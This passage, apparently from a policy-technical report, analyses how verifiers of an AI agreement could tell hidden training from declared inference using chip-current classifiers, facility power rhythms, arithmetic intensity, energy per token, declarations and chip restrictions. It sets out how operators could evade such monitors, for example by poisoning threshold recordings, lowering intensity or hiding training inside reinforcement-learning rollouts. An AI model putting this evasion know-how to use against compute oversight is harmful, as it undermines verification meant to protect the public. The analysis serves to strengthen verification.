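A verifier could reduce false positives by waiting for several alarms in a row before investigating, if false alarms were random. Requiring three would then cut the false-positive rate to about 0.003% and recall only to 97%, so nearly every investigation would find training. But the errors probably depend on the workload. A classifier that mistakes a particular kind of inference for training will keep flagging it for as long as it runs, so waiting for more alarms will not rule it out.

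Prefill could cause many false alarms. It took about 42% of server time at DeepSeek in February 2025. A classifier that flagged all prefill as training, as the hardened forest did with Kimpson's recordings, would raise about 4,200 false alarms per 10,000 windows. If 1% of the windows contained training, at most one alarm in 43 would be correct.

The calculation is more encouraging for compute accounting, where the verifier wants to rule out training on particular chips. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, if 1% of all windows contained training, only about one in 8,700 unflagged windows would contain it. But that assumes the training is as easy to detect as the average run in their data. If it were all disguised by the method that they detected only 43% of the time, 0.6% of unflagged windows would contain training, not much below the 1% among all windows.

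### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's main experiment tested Scher and Thiergart's proposed baseline method by comparing a chip's electrical current with earlier recordings of its declared work. The method can be set up without examples of forbidden training.

Kimpson used an *isolation forest* to measure the mismatch. It repeatedly divides the recorded windows at random values of randomly chosen features. A window unlike the rest takes few divisions to separate, so it gets a high score. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a second set of recordings of declared work. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

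The first recordings covered decoding, prefill and idling. With these, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of hidden training. Kimpson then ran the check on a full day of recordings that contained 188 usable episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It detected all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

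That false-alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. It spent that half-hour decoding and did no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decoding, but a test that short is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour on each chip.

Unlike the intensity cue, the check can accept compute-bound inference if the verifier has recorded it. When the recordings included prefill, the check flagged only 1 of 170 prefill windows, but the forest had been trained on those windows. When Kimpson left prefill out, it flagged all of them. Leaving out idling put the monitor in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls these failures loud, because the verifier can tell from constant alarms on declared work that something is wrong with the recordings.

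Other failures gave no outward sign. In one test, Kimpson left idle periods out of the first set of recordings, which defines normal work, but kept them in the second, which fixes the threshold. Idling then scored as very abnormal and pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on decoding, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

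Training during the recordings that set the threshold could also make the check miss hidden training. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings cut detection of the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero. A verifier would have to watch the recordings being made closely enough to be sure that the operator was not training at the time.

Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. This test would have exposed the monitor with idling in only one set, which flagged just 0.17% of training windows. However, the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recordings flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest hidden run, so the test has to use training that closely resembles the hidden run.

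The recordings also have to cover normal variation. When Kimpson used about four minutes of decoding from a single day, the check flagged 29% of decoding from other days, even though the model was the same. An operator that serves hundreds of models and changes its software every few weeks would need many more recordings and would have to keep renewing them. An alarm would also show only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, which an agreement on training might not restrict.

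### Power readings for a chip and for a whole facility

A verifier might instead use energy to estimate how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this puts only a weak limit on hidden work. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values being multiplied. In one demonstration, a verifier who had a power meter and knew the declared format could not rule out hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared work. The limit fell to 5.9% under several further assumptions, including that the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. At 5.9%, 1,000 A100s would need about 21 months to perform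 10²⁴ hidden operations, compared with three months at 41%.

The power use of a whole data centre can be checked for the rhythm of training. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange data together, so the facility's power rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and built a detector for it that uses no estimate of operations or bytes. The detector subtracts the average power, divides the trace into 16-second pieces and searches for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next, even if it drifts slowly.

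The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a full second removes most of a rhythm that repeats every second. Against the most effective disguises, the detector caught as few as 27% of five-minute observations, but over a full day it caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

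All of these traces came from a model of data-centre power, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked its inference part against real measurements. The simulated training run also accounted for 90% of the peak AI load, so a smaller run in a busy facility would be harder to find. They warn that dedicated prefill pools and offline batch inference may have a rhythm similar to training, because they also repeat large forward passes. These are two of the permitted workloads most likely to have high arithmetic intensity, so they could cause false alarms in power monitoring as well.

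Reinforcement learning is a form of training that can look like inference. In an asynchronous run, most of the chips generate text and never perform a weight update, so their current has no dip to detect and their power may not follow the rhythm of training. The chips that do perform updates may draw only a small part of the facility's power. None of the studies of real chips lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads, so their detection rates may not apply to it, even though it is now a large part of AI training.

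## Whether training needs high intensity or only profits from it

Premise 6 is that an operator cannot cheaply remove the difference between training and inference. Some features of training follow from its definition, so no operator can remove them and still train a model. But training has high arithmetic intensity only because idle arithmetic units waste money, so an operator who is willing to pay can train without it.

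### What training cannot do without

Gradient-based training has to compute gradients and update the weights. This takes a forward pass, a backward pass with about twice as much arithmetic, and enough memory to store the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

The definition does not fix how many tokens share each reading of the weights. For one weight matrix and a batch of n tokens, the gradient is:

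G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Here x₁ is the list of numbers fed into the matrix for the first token, δ₁ is the error signal that came back for it, and so on for the other tokens. Each token contributes one term, and the total does not depend on how the chip groups the terms, apart from rounding. The weight update is therefore the same whether the chip reads the matrix once for thousands of tokens or again for each one, though rereading it means moving more bytes. Training is mathematically possible at any intensity from about 1 FLOP per byte to several thousand.

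Operators choose to train at high arithmetic intensity because a chip costs the same whether its arithmetic units are busy or idle. Low intensity is harder to avoid when decoding for a single user, because each new token depends on the one before, although speculative decoding loosens this constraint.

A verifier could instead check whether the model's weights are changing, since training has to change them. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and could, in principle, detect such changes by logging the contents of the chip's memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But the processor would have access to the model itself, which verifiers hoped to avoid handling by measuring only operations and bytes.

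### The price of lower intensity

Under the roofline formula, the share of its peak arithmetic rate that a chip can reach is at most the workload's intensity divided by the chip's ridge point. An H100 training at 60 FLOP per byte can therefore reach no more than about 20% of its peak. Llama 3 70B, in ordinary decoding with 8,192 tokens of context, can also reach at most roughly 60 FLOP per byte, however many requests it serves.

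The table compares a training run at ordinary intensity, which reaches 40% of peak, with runs at the intensities of various decoding workloads at that context length.

| Intensity of the training run | Decoding workload with the same intensity | Highest share of peak | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | none | 40% (typical) | 29 days | 1,000 |
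| 60 | largest possible batch | 20% | 58 days | 2,000 |
| 33 | 64 requests | 11% | 105 days | 3,600 |
| 8 | 8 requests | 2.7% | 431 days | 14,800 |
| 1.1 | 1 request | 0.4% | 8.6 years | 107,000 |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the additional chips would cost about $30 million in the second row and about $430 million in the fourth. Many governments could pay $30 million for a model they considered strategically important. In the last row, the additional chips would cost more than $3 billion and would be hard to acquire under an agreement that tracks them.

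These figures are minimums, because the formula assumes the memory always runs at full bandwidth. A run at 40% of peak spends 1.5 hours on communication, waiting and other work for every hour of full-speed arithmetic. At 60 FLOP per byte, the memory traffic for that hour of arithmetic would take 4.9 hours. The run would take twice as long if all the other work overlapped with the memory traffic, and 2.6 times as long if none of it did.

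Low intensity slows less efficient runs less. For a run that starts at 20% of peak, which is typical of recent mixture-of-experts models, the same calculation gives a slowdown of between nothing and 1.8 times. The fall in MFU on newer chips has therefore reduced the slowdown that low intensity causes.

### Why 20% is too low an estimate for intensity

Scher and Thiergart suggest a much smaller penalty. They write that an operator could make training resemble inference by running it 20% slower, and elsewhere that imitating inference's utilisation might raise the cost by 20%. They give both figures as examples, without a calculation.

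The estimate is plausible for average utilisation, because training and inference already overlap on that measure. If a training run at 40% of peak took 20% longer, it would average about 33%. NVIDIA's training benchmark for Qwen3-235B reached 32%, while NanoFlow reached 57% when serving a model on A100s.

Intensity is harder to match because idle time does not change it. A run that lost a fifth of its speed to waiting would stay near 2,000. Whatever the cause of the slowdown, an H100 averaging 33% of its peak must have an intensity of at least 98. A 20% loss of speed is therefore not enough to match the long-context decoding in the table, which never exceeds 60. Matching decoding for eight users would make the run take about 15 times as long.

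This is a good reason for a verifier to measure memory traffic as well as utilisation. The advantage is smaller for a run that starts at 20% of peak, because a 20% slowdown would leave it with a minimum possible intensity of 49.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining ways to evade their classifier are not economically viable at frontier scale, provided the operator cannot tamper with the readings. This conclusion may hold for companies, but not necessarily for the states that Scher and Thiergart are concerned about.

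### When training can keep its high intensity

All of these penalties apply only if the agreement restricts inference to low intensity. If it also permits *dense inference*, in which hundreds or thousands of tokens share each reading of the weights, training does not have to lower its intensity. The permitted workload with the highest intensity determines how far training must lower its own, even if most permitted work is decoding for a few users.

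Prefill can do more arithmetic per byte than training. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports measurements of prefill on an A100 with four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion weights. At a prompt length of 4,096 tokens, about 97% of memory bandwidth was idle, and beyond that length MFU exceeded 70% for all four models. Together, these imply an intensity of more than 3,000 FLOP per byte, compared with about 2,000 for a training step on Llama 3 70B. A hardware counter would probably show a lower intensity for both.

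An operator who keeps arithmetic intensity from revealing training therefore faces anything from no slowdown to a hundredfold one, depending mainly on what the agreement permits.

### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari base their energy argument on a necessary property of training. Because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. This difference constrains an operator only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chips processed. At 400 TFLOP/s, an H100 running Llama 3 70B can process about 2,900 prompt tokens per second or train on about 950, and a power meter could show the same reading in both cases.

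The factor of three also holds only when the chip processes tokens equally efficiently in both cases. The following estimates count multiplication by the weights for prefill and training, and all memory traffic for decoding with 8,192 tokens of context. They assume that an H100 runs prefill and training at 40% of peak arithmetic while drawing its full 700 watts, and decodes at full memory bandwidth while drawing 55% of that power.

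| Work with Llama 3 70B | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.25 joules |
| Training | 0.74 joules |
| Decoding, 64 requests at once | 0.56 joules |
| Decoding, 8 requests at once | 2.3 joules |
| Decoding, 1 request | 16 joules |

Training takes three times as much energy per token as prefill but a third as much as decoding for eight users at once. A verifier who knew the total number of tokens would still need to know how many came from each kind of work and how many requests the chips served at once.

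One way to find out is to record the traffic to and from the chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tests another approach, limiting communication between chips, but also describes *network taps* that could log the tokens entering and leaving an inference server. A separate cluster could then re-run the work and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further by proposing records that identify each forward pass, the hardware it ran on, and when it ran.

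The records would have to show which input came from a cache. More than half of DeepSeek's input did, so a verifier who counted all of it as newly processed would greatly overestimate energy use.

With complete records, the verifier could check the declared work directly by re-running a sample of it. Energy use would then help show whether the chips had also done undeclared work. This second check would be rough, given how much Kimpson, Baker and Graham found energy per operation to vary on an A100.

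### Permitting only low-intensity inference

An agreement could restore the difference between training and inference by limiting the average intensity of permitted work. This would slow training, but it would also make serving users more expensive.

The service in the earlier example runs Llama 3 70B on four H100s, with 2,000-token prompts and 300-token answers. When it serves 64 requests together, its intensity averages 296 across both phases. The operator could meet a lower limit by serving fewer requests at a time. The table compares the chip time per request under such a limit with the effect of the same limit on a training run that would otherwise reach 40% of peak.

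| Average intensity | Requests served together | Chip time per request | Length of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 296 | 64 | 1× | 1× |
| 58 | 8 | 3.5× | at least 2× |
| 8 | 1 | 24× | at least 15× |

A limit of 58 would require the honest operator to use 3.5 times as many chips, while the prohibited run might take only twice as long. The rule could therefore burden permitted users more than a violator. The operator could instead keep batching 64 requests and slow down only the prefill, but it would still need about three times as many chips.

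The burden would vary between services. A service that handles long contexts with ordinary attention would lose less, because its intensity is already low. A company that uses its chips only to turn documents into embeddings would need about five times as many chips to do the same work at 60 FLOP per byte.

Engineers could build performance limits into the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes four small controls that restrict a chip's resources while it runs. Cutting a resource to an eighth can reduce performance by up to 80%, and the chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. However, because the controls use established techniques for managing caches and data traffic, they might slow memory-bound decoding more than compute-bound training, the opposite of what this kind of agreement requires.

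### Requiring operators to declare dense work

A less restrictive rule would permit dense inference but require operators to declare it. The verifier would then take high intensity as evidence of dense work, not necessarily of training, and look for a matching declaration. An operator who ran prefill without declaring it would break the rule even if no training took place.

The rule could cover a large amount of work. If it applied to all work above 60 FLOP per byte, DeepSeek would have had to declare nearly everything in its service. This would include decoding as well as prefill, because the arithmetic rate of the decoding chips implies an intensity of at least 88 FLOP per byte when attention is included.

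Checking the declarations would take relatively little computing, because the verifier could re-run a random sample. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to its records in advance, so it cannot alter them after learning which ones the verifier has chosen. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP, carried out over a year alongside prefill on the scale of DeepSeek's, would account for about 12% of the dense arithmetic. If the verifier sampled in proportion to arithmetic, 24 samples would have a 95% chance of including part of the run.

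This calculation assumes that re-running a sample always exposes a false declaration. The main drawback for honest operators would be a loss of secrecy, since someone would have to re-run their models on their users' data in a place both sides trusted.

### Allowing only chips with low ridge points

An agreement could also restrict hardware to chips with fast memory and little arithmetic capacity, which can decode well but train slowly whatever software they run. The H20 comes close, with 15% of the H100's peak 16-bit arithmetic rate and 119% of its memory bandwidth.

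The training row below assumes 40% of peak, and the others assume the chips reach their roofline limits. The inference rows are for Llama 3 70B on four chips.

| Job | H100 | H20 | H20 time relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP of training on 1,000 chips | 29 days | 195 days | 6.7× |
| Prefill for a 2,000-token prompt | 72 ms | 481 ms | 6.7× |
| Decoding pass, 1 request, 8,192 tokens of context | 10.7 ms | 8.9 ms | 0.84× |
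| Decoding pass, 64 requests, 8,192 tokens of context | 23 ms | 20 ms | 0.84× |
| 64 complete requests, 2,000 tokens in and 300 out | 8.7 s | 36 s | 4.1× |

Restricting operators to H20s would slow training more than it would slow even a busy inference service, so it would target training better than a limit on arithmetic intensity would. A service with short prompts and few users would become slightly faster. But an operator with many users would need about four times as many chips, mainly because of prefill.

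Some operators may be better off buying a chip of this kind anyway. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that companies smaller than the largest cloud providers need chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory, because decoding for a modest number of users leaves most of a conventional chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Its recommended design also has lower memory bandwidth, which would make the chips cheaper and easier to manufacture while high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

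A low ridge point does not prevent training. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, one of its leading models, on H20s. The paper's claim that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance cannot refer to peak arithmetic, but this does not affect its account of which chips Tencent used. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also wrote that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

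An operator can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. At the relative prices in the *RollArt* experiments, H20s provide 45% as much arithmetic per dollar as H800s, so training takes about 2.2 times as long for the same spending, rather than 6.7 times as long with the same number of chips. An agreement that relied on low ridge points would also have to limit the number of chips.

The restriction would make the intensity cue less useful, because H20s become compute-bound at much smaller decoding batches than H100s. The protection would come from the H20's low arithmetic rate.

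### Memory bandwidth in export rules

US export controls already use memory bandwidth as a criterion, but they restrict chips that have too much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reports that in April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials also cited the H20's potential use in supercomputers. Intel reportedly gave its customers thresholds that included 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025). The H20 has almost three times that much.

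BIS, the US export-control agency, later relaxed the policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. A chip qualifies only if its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second and its *total processing performance* (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the peak arithmetic rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 qualifies, with 4,800 GB per second and a TPP of about 15,800.

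A chip at exactly those two limits would have a 16-bit ridge point of about 202. But the rule caps each value separately, without limiting their ratio, so a chip with much slower memory and a far higher ridge point would also qualify.

A limit on memory bandwidth does little to prevent training. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with 40% less bandwidth and found that prefill took only 17% longer, mostly because of memory-bound steps such as normalisation. A training step should slow by a similar amount, since its large multiplications have the same shapes, but decoding for one user could take about 68% longer. A rule meant to allow inference while restricting training would therefore limit arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth.

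The newest US rule comes closer to that, though for other reasons. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. About 760 H100s would reach that total, as would about 5,100 chips with the H20's specifications. The H20-type chips would have the same combined peak arithmetic rate as the H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth, making them much better at decoding for small numbers of users but no better at training.

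### Inference-only chips

A chip that could run models but not train them would make much of the monitoring unnecessary. Its owner would not have to disclose what it was running, and the verifier would only have to confirm the chip's type and that nobody had modified it. Scher and Thiergart cite products from Groq, Amazon and the start-up Etched as chips designed mainly for inference. They rate the general approach as moderately feasible within one to four years and recommend starting work on it early.

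However, existing inference chips are not necessarily bad at training. Scher and Thiergart cite an engineer's account of adapting Amazon's Inferentia chip for training, and they think operators could repurpose some other designs without much effort. Chips that can perform operations only in a fixed order may be harder to adapt. The *Summary* (2026) of their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report notes that most chips used to run AI can also train it.

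Prefill is part of the difficulty. The backward pass uses matrices of the same sizes as the forward pass, so a chip that processes long prompts quickly already has most of the arithmetic capacity that training needs. Designers would have to restrict something else, such as memory, links to other chips or the operations the chip accepts. They would also have to expect a determined state to spend heavily on overcoming the restriction.

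Designers could avoid this conflict by making a chip only for decoding, with too little arithmetic capacity to train efficiently. Operators would then need other chips for prefill. *HBM Is Not All You Need* gives a commercial reason to divide the work this way, which is that prefill does not need expensive high-bandwidth memory. In its tests with a 32-billion-weight model, four Tenstorrent cards with cheaper graphics memory were about as fast as one A100 in prefill, at about a tenth of the price per card. Separating the phases might therefore cost honest operators little or even save them money. The verifier could concentrate on the prefill chips, which would still have enough arithmetic capacity to be useful for training.

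A decode-only chip could still contribute to a training run, because reinforcement learning requires generating rollouts. In large asynchronous runs, most of the chips do this work. A developer could use decode-only chips for all of it and would need conventional chips only for the updates.
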